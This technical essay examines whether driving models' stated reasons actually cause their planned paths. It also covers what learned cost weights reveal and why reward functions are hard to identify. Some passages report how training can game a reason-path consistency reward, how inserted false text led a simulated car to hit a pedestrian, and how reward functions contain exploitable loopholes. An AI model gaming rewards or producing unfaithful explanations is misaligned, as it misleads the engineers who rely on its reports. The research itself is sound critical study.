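The training method gives some cause for doubt. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA attached reasons to 700,000 video segments of human driving, using human annotators for some and language models such as GPT-5 for the rest. The annotator first lists possible causes from the two seconds before the driver's decision, so that later events can't serve as reasons. The annotator then looks at the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and links the two in a short text. The procedure is careful, but it trains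 the network to output the explanation an observer would write, after the fact, for somebody else's driving.

A second stage of training uses reinforcement learning. One of its rewards is 1 if the braking and steering in the planned path match the text, and 0 if they don't. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved the consistency between reasons and actions by 37%. Training can increase this reward by changing the path to fit the text or the text to fit the path, and only the first makes the text a cause of the path.

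Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 outputs of the newer Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the text cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 came with a path that carried out the stated manoeuvre, so about half of all outputs had both a reliable reason and a matching path. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so this isn't the rate in ordinary driving. The reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases, for instance, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

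An engineer could still use a mismatch between the text and the path as a warning without believing that the text explains the car's behaviour. Among the paths with reliable reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched ones were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones.

A match between the text and the path does not show that the text influenced the path, because both might be separate responses to the same scene. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes designs in which text and path come from shared visual features and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. To test for influence, Manalu and colleagues kept the images the same, changed the text and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives the results for three models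 on the same set of recordings.

| Model | Path went to the stated side | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 26% | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 7% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | under 1% | 19% |

AutoVLA nearly always went to the side its text named, and did so in 187 of 202 cases on another dataset. But its path depended more on whether there was any text than on which decision the text stated. Rewriting the decision had more effect on the Alpamayo models, though their paths went to the stated side only about half the time.

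That last result probably makes the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. Manalu and colleagues judged whether a path went left or right by where it ended, and on a road that bends right, a small move to the left within the lane can still end on the right. For this reason, Yu and colleagues' automatic check compares paths with the lanes. Even so, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had no more effect than rewording it. The model seems to plan much the same path without its reasons, although false reasons can change the path.

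Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. In every case they examined, the new text no longer mentioned the object, so the stated reasons responded to what was in the scene. However, the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre stated in the new text.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar split between agreement and influence in a simulator. The text of a model called ORION agreed with its speeding up or slowing down in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene. The text also changed ORION's planned path, but apparently not through its meaning. They inserted one text that had accompanied braking at every step of a drive on an empty road, and it shortened the planned path at 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it at 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres.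 Repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect.

The meaning of the text did affect what Alpamayo 1.5 planned. On an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, while a text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting a text about a car ahead, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind its usual position after about six seconds. They also placed a real obstacle on the road and inserted a text stating that the road was clear. When the obstacle was a pedestrian near the kerb, the vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials with the false text but always stopped without it. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect.

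These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real images, and poor recognition of simulated ones may have given the text more influence. That would also help to explain why Manalu and colleagues found a smaller influence on real recordings. The crashes still point to a trade-off. The text can help to explain the path only if it influences the path, but that influence also allows a false statement to cause an accident.

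A model that answers causal questions well may also plan poorly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Most questions had only two possible answers, and the best model got 70.6% right. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was not correlated with how well the planned paths fitted the changed situation. With so few models, the comparison could easily have missed a weak correlation, but it should have revealed a strong one.

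*Commit2Drive* (2026) similarly summarises earlier audits as finding that the reasons are often ungrounded or only weakly tied to the path. Better training may well improve this. According to Nguyen and colleagues, texts had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5, which has a reinforcement-learning stage, as on Alpamayo-R1, whose released version lacks it. But even a perfectly faithful explanation, such as "slowing down for the cyclist", names one cause without specifying how much delay would have been too much.

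### Features inside a small planner

Gagvani and colleagues built a small planner with one front camera and looked for explanations in its internal activity. The planner's main internal state is a list of 384 numbers, which at first represents only the car's last four seconds of motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). Four processing blocks then add information from the image. Finally, the planner generates 50 candidate paths, scores each one and picks the one with the lowest score.

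The model is trained to make the score predict a path's average distance from the human's path, so a score of 2 means the path should be about two metres from where a human would drive. The score resembles a total cost, but it has no separate parts for safety, comfort or delay, so it can't be split the way a weighted sum can.

To find out what the list contains, Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, the method that Motzkus and Bernhard used on GTRS. The one for the final block had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at once. The team grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four groups, for slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. They could recover the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy by checking which group was most active in a scene, although neither the autoencoder nor the grouping had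 used the instruction as a label.

The figure reveals little about the planner, because the route instruction that the autoencoder recovered was one of the planner's inputs. Recovering it is still a reasonable check of the method. Most of the scenes also involved driving straight on. The accuracy was 99.8% for these, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. Together, these figures imply that always answering "straight" would have been right about 80% to 90% of the time. The division into slow and fast driving also reflects an input, the car's past motion.

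A separate experiment measured how much the camera contributed. The team ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route instructions and two past motions (standing still and driving steadily at about 6 metres per second). They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, past motion or both | 18.5% |
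| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and past motion in combination | 16.9% |

The planner uses its camera, but about two-thirds of the variation was unrelated to the image. These shares depend on the settings the team chose. For example, the settings included both standing still and driving at 6 metres per second, and a smaller difference in speed would probably have given past motion a smaller share.

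Gagvani and colleagues next tried to connect features with things in the street. They used an image-editing program to turn green lights red, or to add stop signs and pedestrians, while keeping the route and past motion the same. In one scene, turning the light red changed the plan from driving on to stopping, and a few features changed strongly. They then strengthened features one at a time in the original scenes and measured the planned braking. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, strengthening it should make the car brake harder.

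Even among the features that responded most to the edits, braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Knowing what activates a feature was therefore a poor guide to what the feature does. Some of the noise may come from the images, since the editing program occasionally made other changes, such as deleting parked cars while adding a stop sign.

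Some individual features had much clearer effects. Strengthening feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. This feature was the best of several hundred candidates for controlling braking, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single feature can reliably affect the plan.

The team also tried to improve the planner with the features. On average, the path it chose ranked only 16.7th out of the 50 candidates by closeness to the human's path. A small added network used the features to predict and correct errors in the scores. This improved the average rank to 15.6 and reduced the distance from the human path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres on an average error of 1.40 metres. The same correction using the raw internal activity, without an autoencoder, achieved 80% of that gain, so using the sparse features instead reduced the distance by only about one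 more centimetre.

All of these tests were open-loop, which matters especially for the braking experiments. Braking changes a car's recent motion, and recent motion strongly affects the features. A feature that increases braking in a single recorded moment could become weaker or stronger as the car slows down, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Features in driving world models

A driving world model predicts how the scene will develop as well as what the car should do. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*. They used blocks of up to four related features, reasoning that something like a car may be too varied for one feature to capture. They also let neighbouring parts of the image share information, which helps with large objects such as roads.

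Tao and colleagues compared the active blocks with automatically produced labels for about 300 camera images, using F1, a measure of overlap that is 1 for a perfect match. With their method, the best single block for roads scored 0.67 on average. The average over cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights was only about 0.35, so many blocks matched the named objects loosely. The researchers also point out that agreement with the labels doesn't show that a block affects the driving.

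They tested this in two simulated scenes where the SimWAM model had planned a path that hit a truck. In one, they increased activity in a block that responded to the backs of cars, and in the other, they switched off a block that responded to roads. The new plans avoided the trucks in all three runs of each scene. In the first scene, the car also made as much progress as the benchmark requires for full marks.

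However, the changes were about 10 times as large as the model's original activity in the first scene and 2.5 times as large in the second. Tao and colleagues also found them by trying many changes on those same scenes. Changes that large might slow the car for reasons unrelated to what the block normally responds to. Smaller changes, tested on new scenes and compared with changes of the same size to unrelated blocks, would be much better evidence.

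### Detection without a trade-off

Experiments on networks can show that a planner responds to a red light, relies on its own past motion or brakes harder when a certain feature is stronger. These findings help locate faults, and some would be hard to get by watching the car. But none of these experiments has produced an explicit trade-off, such as how many seconds a planner will delay to give a cyclist another half metre.

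To find a fixed trade-off between closeness and delay inside a network, researchers would have to identify features for each and show that the choice of path depends on them in a stable proportion. In a scene where the car is waiting behind a cyclist, they could strengthen the delay feature until the plan changed to passing, and measure how much more strengthening was needed when the gap was smaller. They would then have to repeat this on other streets. There may be no stable proportion to find, since behaviour cloning does not require a network to treat delay the same way behind a cyclist as behind a bus.

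Alpamayo-R1 has an explicit trade-off in its training. One of the rewards in the reinforcement-learning stage combines distance from the human's path, collisions and jerk, each with its own weight. Those weights show what the engineers wanted, but the finished network doesn't calculate this sum when it drives, so reading them would not reveal how it balances jerk against the risk of collision.

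## What the size of a weight means

A weighted-sum planner has explicit trade-offs, but people can easily misread them. Ranking the learned weights is usually a poor way to tell what mattered most to the drivers. The size of a weight depends on the sub-cost's unit, how much the sub-cost normally varies, whether the planner squares it, how often the planner adds it to the total, and whether other sub-costs measure the same thing.

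### The weights that DIPP learned

Huang and colleagues published the weights that DIPP learned from the Waymo recordings. Each cost in the table is (weight × amount)². This omits DIPP's factor of ½, which does not affect comparisons. The example amounts are invented.

| Sub-cost | Weight | Example amount | Cost of that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the speed limit | 0.055 | 5 m/s | 0.076 |
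| Acceleration | 0.29 | 2 m/s² | 0.336 |
| Jerk | 0.13 | 2 m/s³ | 0.068 |
| Steering angle | 0.014 | 0.1 rad | 0.000002 |
| Steering rate | 0.46 | 0.1 rad/s | 0.002 |
| Distance from the lane centre | 0.31 | 0.5 m | 0.024 |
| Heading relative to the lane | 3.23 | 0.1 rad | 0.104 |
| Traffic lights | 10 (fixed) | | |
| Safety distance | 10 (fixed) | | |

Heading has by far the largest learned weight in DIPP, 59 times the weight on speed. But pointing 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from the lane direction adds 0.104 to the cost, and driving 5 m/s below the limit adds 0.076, so DIPP penalizes the two faults about equally. Steering rate has the second-largest weight, yet the example steering rate adds almost nothing to the cost.

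Most of the factor of 59 comes from the choice of unit. A radian is about 57 degrees, and a car in its lane almost never points that far off course. If Huang and colleagues had measured heading in degrees, the planner would have chosen exactly the same trajectories, but its heading weight would have been 0.056, nearly identical to the 0.055 for speed.

This supports Huang and colleagues' warning that their learned weights may not reflect those in human driving. The learned weights did lead to fewer failures than hand-set ones, but that comparison tested the whole set of weights together with the rest of DIPP, so it doesn't justify ranking the individual weights.

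The engineers fixed the two weights of 10 by hand, so these weights aren't evidence that drivers put safety first. Training could change the balance between safety and everything else only by raising or lowering the seven learned weights. If DIPP measures in metres how far the car intrudes into its safety distance, the weighting is very cautious, because an intrusion of just under 8 centimetres is penalised as heavily as standing still on a road with a 50 km/h limit.

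### Squares, repetition and overlap

In a plain weighted sum, each unit of a sub-cost adds the same amount to the total. Squaring makes large amounts add disproportionately more. With DIPP's weight of 0.29, braking at 1 m/s² has a cost of 0.084 and braking at 3 m/s² has a cost of 0.757, nine times as much. If the planner adds up these costs second by second, losing 3 m/s in one second of hard braking has three times the cost of losing it in three seconds of gentle braking, a difference that can't be seen from the weight alone.

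Squares also make it hard to compare weights across planners. DIPP puts its weights inside the square, while other planners put theirs in front of it. If DIPP's weights were moved in front, its heading weight would be about 3,450 times its speed weight. The ratio can therefore be 59, 3,450 or almost exactly 1 without any change in how the planner drives.

Some sub-costs also count at every moment of a trip, while others count only once. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward function of CIRL, a 2018 program that learned to drive in a simulator. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed. CIRL lost 100 points for hitting another vehicle, but ten times a second it gained as many points as its speed in km/h. At 60 km/h it gained 600 points a second, so the collision penalty cancelled the points from a sixth of a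 second of driving.

When sub-costs overlap, the penalty for one thing is spread across several weights. An abrupt stop usually involves both strong braking and high jerk, so DIPP penalises it twice. Braking at 3 m/s² with a jerk of 3 m/s³ adds 0.757 + 0.152 = 0.909 to the cost, and a reader who looked at only one of the two weights would underestimate how strongly DIPP avoids such stops. Knox and colleagues give the example of a function that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car itself twice. They suggest separating out the shared part, but add that this isn't always straightforward.

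Overlap between terms may also explain why DIPP's weight on steering angle is so small (0.014). The terms for steering rate, heading and lane position already penalise most unnecessary steering, so the small weight is poor evidence that drivers don't mind swerving. Overlap is also one reason several sets of weights can fit the same recordings.

### Importance depends on the range

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with conflicting advantages, use the same kind of sum. Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, credit it to a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa and call it the most common model for decisions with several objectives. Each option typically gets a score on each criterion, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 100 for the best. The analyst multiplies the scores by weights that add up to 1, then adds the results. A weight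 expresses how much it matters to go from the worst level to the best on that criterion, so analysts call it a swing weight.

Asking people how important each criterion is does not produce such weights. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls this a common mistake of inexperienced analysts and "not a valid approach". People may give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even if the safest and least safe options are almost equally safe. The guide recommends asking them to imagine an option that is worst on every criterion, and then, for each criterion, an option that is best on that criterion and worst on all the others. People rank and rate these improvements over the first option, and the analyst scales the ratings to add up to 1.

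Suppose that every way of dealing with the cyclist leaves a gap of between 1.4 and 1.5 metres and delays the car by between 0 and 30 seconds. A passenger might say that the 30 seconds matter four times as much as the 10 centimetres, which makes 10 centimetres worth 7.5 seconds and gives swing weights of 0.8 for delay and 0.2 for the gap. The low weight for the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the passenger is careless about cyclists. If the gap could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, and every centimetre mattered equally, the same passenger should value the full range of gaps at 37.5 seconds. The weights would be about 0.56 for the gap and 0.44 for delay, although the passenger's preferences hadn't changed.

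People often fail to make this adjustment. Baron's *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000) cites Keeney, who called this "the most common critical mistake", and a 1995 experiment by Fischer about choosing a job. Participants rated the importance of a $10,000 difference in salary and a difference in holiday of either 10 or 20 days. They did not rate the holiday difference as more important when it was doubled. Someone who rated holiday half as important as salary in both cases would be valuing a day off at $500 in the first and $250 in the second. Fischer's own paper, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, confirms that direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. According to Baron, people did better when they compared the two differences directly.

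Asking drivers whether safety matters more than time would therefore do little to show whether a planner's weights are right. But an engineer can turn a weight in a plain sum into something like a swing weight by multiplying it by the range of its sub-cost among the candidate trajectories. In the earlier example with two candidates, lost progress had the smallest weight, 0.5, but it ranged over 6 units, so its swing of 3 was the largest.

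Some engineers put the sub-costs on a common scale. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, for example, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) rescale the main terms in their driving reward to between 0 and 1 to make the weights easier to compare. This removes the problem of units, but the meaning of a weight still depends on what the engineers count as 1. If discomfort reaches 1 only in an emergency stop, ordinary discomfort will be close to 0, and even a large weight will have little effect.

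### Exchange rates

Weights are better read in pairs, as exchange rates. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much people must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. In a plain weighted sum, one unit of sub-cost i is worth wᵢ/wⱼ units of sub-cost j. With weights of 4 for clearance and 0.5 for lost progress, the planner would give up 8 units of progress to avoid coming one metre closer than the safe gap. Measuring the gap in centimetres would change the clearance weight to 0.04, but the planner would still give up 8 units of progress per metre.

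Exchange rates also relate DIPP's weights to familiar situations. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, staying behind a cyclist at 15 km/h means driving 9.7 m/s below the limit. If DIPP adds up the two terms over the same moments, the penalty for this equals the penalty for driving 1.7 metres from the lane centre. At any given moment, waiting therefore adds a slightly smaller penalty than driving two metres from the centre. But waiting can last much longer than passing, so passing may still have the lower total penalty.

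When cost terms are squared, the exchange rate between them depends on the situation, even though the weights are fixed. Suppose DIPP could reduce a heading error from 0.10 to 0.09 radians by driving more slowly. If the car was already 5 m/s below the limit, the improvement would be worth slowing by up to another 0.6 m/s. If it was only 1 m/s below, the same improvement would be worth slowing by up to another 1.7 m/s. An exchange rate for DIPP is therefore incomplete without a starting point.

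Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At that price, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is worth $11.60. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20 (an invented figure), a car should accept a delay of about 35 minutes to avoid that risk. People may object to either price, but they can see what it means, which they can't do with a safety weight of 10.

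A fixed exchange rate can describe a planner exactly but describe people poorly. In one of Baron's experiments, 53 participants said how much more they would pay for a CD player or a television at a nearer shop. Their answers implied a value of about $16 an hour for a $90 CD player and about $29 an hour for a $270 television. People seem to judge a sum of money partly as a share of the price. Baron also cites a study by Jones-Lee and colleagues in which people would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. If drivers' choices on the road are similarly inconsistent, a learned exchange rate is at best an average over many different ones.

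### The crash rate that a reward function accepts

Exchange rates can show whether a driving program has been given a sensible attitude to danger. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. They developed eight checks. Four of these identify actual faults:

- The function rewards a style of driving rather than good results.
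- It ranks two trips in the opposite order from people.
- It accepts too much risk.
- It contains a loophole that the program can learn to exploit.

The other four are warning signs: missing terms, overlapping terms, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description. Thirteen of the 19 functions clearly rewarded a style of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre or not changing lanes. These habits usually help, but a driver should sometimes change lanes, for example to get away from an erratic driver. All eight teams that explained how they designed their function had adjusted it until the program drove satisfactorily. The weights therefore partly reflected what made training work, not just what the engineers wanted.

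Knox and colleagues checked how ten reward functions rank trips by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. People would presumably prefer the parked car. Of the nine functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crashing car a higher score, mainly because it had collected so much reward before the crash.

For the other two functions, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Let G be the total reward for a trip. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

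G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

At that point, the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The trip with the crash adds half a route, so the distance per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

In the paper's example, a crash is worth −10, staying parked −5 and success 10. Driving and staying parked then have equal expected value when the probability of success is p = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway along it on average, the function scores driving as no worse than staying parked even with a crash every 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km.

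The table applies this to four of the functions, which come from Cai, Isele, Dosovitskiy, and CIRL. Cai's program drove through crowds in simulation, Isele's crossed junctions, and Dosovitskiy's drove in CARLA, a simulator of city streets.

| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Distance per crash at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |
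| Isele (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Dosovitskiy (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none, since even a certain crash beats parking |
| CIRL (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | none, for the same reason |

(For the crash in the first row, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but that doesn't match their p of 0.9617. The reward formula they give produces −2,342, which does.)

A large penalty can be misleading. Cai's function subtracts one point per second of driving and more than 2,300 for a crash at 1.35 m/s, about walking pace, so a crash is as bad as almost 39 minutes of driving. But each route is only 40 metres long, and finishing one is worth 89 points more than staying parked, so 25 successful trips, or about 1 km of driving, make up for a crash. This result depends on the time limit. Knox and colleagues assumed that a parked car loses points for 120 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds, it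 would take 3.2 km of successful driving to make up for a crash.

Dosovitskiy's function gives one point per metre travelled and multiplies collision damage by 0.00002, a weight nobody can judge without knowing the scale of the damage. As Knox and colleagues describe it, damage runs from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. If damage ran from 0 to 10 million instead, the same weight would make a wreck as bad as losing 200 metres.

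For comparison, Knox and colleagues used collisions reported to the police in the United States. They included drivers aged 50 to 60, who drive furthest between collisions, and drivers aged 16 and 17, who drive the shortest distance. They also roughly estimated the risk for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying the teenagers' risk by 37. Even the strictest of the nine functions, Cai's, would accept a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

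This comparison is somewhat unfair to Cai's function, since many bumps at walking pace would never be reported to the police. Another of the nine functions came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not have to meet real safety standards. The calculations also rely on guesses about route lengths and speeds. But such errors could be large and still not explain a 2,000-fold gap, and a function that scores a guaranteed crash above staying parked is flawed whatever crash rate is used.

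Engineers may have chosen these small penalties deliberately, because a program that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty for crashing is too large. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. This seems better than keeping the small penalty in the final function.

### Applying the test to learned weights

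The engineers in this survey designed the reward functions by hand, and their programs drove in simulators. The results don't show that weights learned from human driving allow equally reckless driving. But the same checks work for any cost function, and Knox and colleagues recommend them for learned ones. They point out that nobody can compare a learned function with an unknown true one, so the checks offer at least a partial test.

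A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead doesn't calculate a total for the trip, so engineers would have to compare risk and delay within a single plan. If a planner multiplies the probability of a collision by 1,000 and each second of delay by 0.5, it would accept a collision risk of 1 in 2,000 to save one second. If it faced such a choice once per kilometre and always took the risk, it would crash about every 2,000 km. The collision weight would have to be 500,000 to reduce that to one crash per million kilometres, so a collision weight can be far too small even when it is 2,000 times the delay weight.

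The short horizon does keep such planners from crashing to end a long wait. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a program facing an obstacle that blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but the program may crash because the penalty for waiting keeps growing. If the penalty is 0.1 per second of waiting and 10 for a collision, waiting has the higher penalty after 100 seconds. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead counts a waiting penalty of at most 1, so with these numbers it would keep waiting.

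Learning from recordings is unlikely to set the collision weight well. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends so much on the size of the other terms. A learned collision weight is also hard to interpret, because ordinary recordings contain few or no collisions. Any weight high enough to rule out the crashes that drivers avoided will fit the recordings about equally well, whether it implies one crash per thousand kilometres or one per million. The learned weight will then depend on the engineers' choices, such as the required margin or the penalty on large weights.

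## Why the same driving fits many sets of weights

Like the collision weight, weights that matter on every trip can be hard to determine from recordings. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) gives a simple example. A driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Each option has a safety score and a progress score from −1 to 1, where higher is better. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. The driver waits.

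If the driver maximises a weighted sum, with a safety weight s and a progress weight p that add up to 1, waiting must score at least as much as turning:

0.5s + 0.1p ≥ −0.9s + p

Replacing p with 1 − s gives s ≥ 0.9/2.3, or about 0.39, so every safety weight from 0.39 to 1 fits. The driver might care somewhat more about progress than about safety, or might not care about progress at all.

The range also depends on what the driver expected. If the oncoming car slows down instead, waiting scores 0.8 and 0.1, and turning scores 0.2 and −0.5. A driver who knows the car will speed up needs a safety weight of at least 0.39 to wait. A driver who judges each option by its best outcome needs a weight of at least 0.35. A driver who judges each option by its worst outcome would wait with any weights, so we could learn nothing about the weights from that choice.

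Weights are identifiable if unlimited data could single them out. Inverse reinforcement learning has had to deal with unidentifiable rewards from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which reward functions fit a person who always acts optimally. A function fits if switching to a different action once, in any situation, would not raise the person's expected total reward. A function that rewards everything equally always fits, and many others usually do too. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the researchers chose the rule, so the behaviour alone does not determine the answer.

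### Where the ambiguity comes from

With maximum entropy, all the weights can be large simply because a driver chooses consistently. Some models represent consistency with a separate parameter, β, and make the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(−β w · c), but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. Weights of 4 on clearance and 0.5 on lost progress with β = 1 give exactly the same probabilities as weights of 2 and 0.25 with β = 2. The exchange rate between clearance and progress is 8 in both cases, so the ambiguity doesn't affect it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave β out because of this ambiguity.

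Adding certain terms to a reward function also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The best-known way to do this is potential shaping. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and adds the change in that number to the reward for each step:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. The same holds for costs. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 5 while the car is alongside a cyclist and 0 otherwise.

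| Step | Original cost | Cost after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind for one more step | 2 | 2 |
| Move out over the line | 1 | 6 |
| Pull back in ahead of the cyclist | 1 | −4 |

Passing has a total cost of 2 with either function, and waiting for two steps has a total cost of 4, so the car passes. But someone reading the shaped costs would think the driver strongly dislikes crossing the line and enjoys coming back. A planner that looks only one step ahead would pass with the original costs but wait with the shaped ones.

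A list of named sub-costs rules out most such additions, but not all. Lubashevsky, Wagner and Mahnke show in *Towards the fundamentals of car following theory* that a driver's ranking of possible paths determines the cost per second only up to a positive factor and an added term. For a driver who plans over a fixed distance, the added term can be proportional to speed. Over 200 metres, a penalty of 1 per second for each metre per second adds 200 whether the driver travels at 10 m/s (20 seconds × 10) or 20 m/s (10 seconds × 20). We therefore can't tell from the driver's choices whether their cost includes this penalty.

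Some sub-costs rise and fall together. Suppose a planner has one sub-cost for metres of lost progress and another for average speed below the limit, in m/s. Over a ten-second plan on a single road, driving 1 m/s below the limit adds 10 to the first and 1 to the second. Respective weights of 0.5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 0.7 and −2 all give a penalty of 5 for each 1 m/s, although the −2 seems to show that the driver likes going slowly. More recordings of that road would not show which weights are right.

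Other sub-costs, such as penalties for near misses, are almost never active. Suppose a driver could have chosen a near miss or a normal pass in each of 1,000 scenes, and always passed normally. Suppose also that the two options have the same cost apart from the near-miss penalty. A maximum-entropy model with a weight of 10 on near misses would pass normally in all 1,000 scenes 96% of the time, and one with a weight of 1,000 would do so practically always. Yet the larger weight implies that the driver would accept a hundred times as much delay to avoid a near miss.

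Finally, the list may lack something that drivers respond to, and the other weights then change to make up for it. Suppose drivers keep away from the kerb partly to give cyclists room and partly to avoid potholes, and every recorded road has both. If each metre closer to the kerb adds 3 to the drivers' cost because of the cyclist and 2 because of the potholes, a planner without a pothole sub-cost will learn a clearance weight of 5. On a smooth road, it will give cyclists more room than these drivers would.

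A program can also be wrong about which options the driver had. If a parked van blocked the driver's view of the empty oncoming lane, the driver may have waited because passing looked impossible. A program that counts passing as an available option will attribute the wait to caution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a finding by Freedman and colleagues that wrong assumptions about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for what a program learns.

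### What unlimited data could settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity would remain with unlimited data, and shows that the amount depends on how people choose.

If people always act optimally, their behaviour is consistent with every reward function that makes exactly the same actions best. Narrowing the reward function down even this far requires observing what they would do in every situation. In situations missing from the recordings, the reward function can be almost anything.

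People who choose partly at random reveal more about their weights, because how often they make a poorer choice depends on how much worse it is. Suppose the driver turning right faced the same scene 100 times and waited 73 times. With β = 1, this gives a safety weight of about 0.82, instead of a range from 0.39 to 1. But with β = 2, the weight is 0.61, so a precise estimate from one scene is accurate only if the assumed β is. A second scene with different scores could determine both the weight and β.

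Skalse and colleagues prove that if the noise follows the assumed pattern and its level is known, only two kinds of change to the reward function remain undetectable in the situations that people can reach. One is potential shaping, and the other is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, suppose that cyclists in a town swerve during 10% of passes. A driver with a penalty of 20 for passing a cyclist who swerves, and no penalty otherwise, has an average penalty of 2 per pass. A driver who dislikes passing itself, with a penalty of 2 every time, has the same average. Both will make the same choices, so recordings from that town can't show which driver is afraid of swerving cyclists.

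### When the ambiguity is harmless

Engineers who only want a car that drives well may not care which explanation is right. The guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues took from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) holds whatever the real weights are. Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that if people choose with the assumed kind of noise, all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank all possible behaviours the same way, as long as the environment doesn't change. If people are perfectly optimal, the fitting functions agree on the best behaviour but may rank the rest differently.

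This is a good reply if the goal is imitation, but Skalse and Abate point out that understanding people's motives requires inferring their real preferences.

The reply also fails when the car leaves familiar conditions. In a town where cyclists swerve during 30% of passes, passing costs an average of 6 for the driver who fears that a cyclist will swerve, but still 2 for the driver who just dislikes passing. If waiting costs 4, the first driver now waits and the second still passes. A planner that learned the wrong driver's reward function would therefore make the wrong choice here, even though it would have driven perfectly in the old town.

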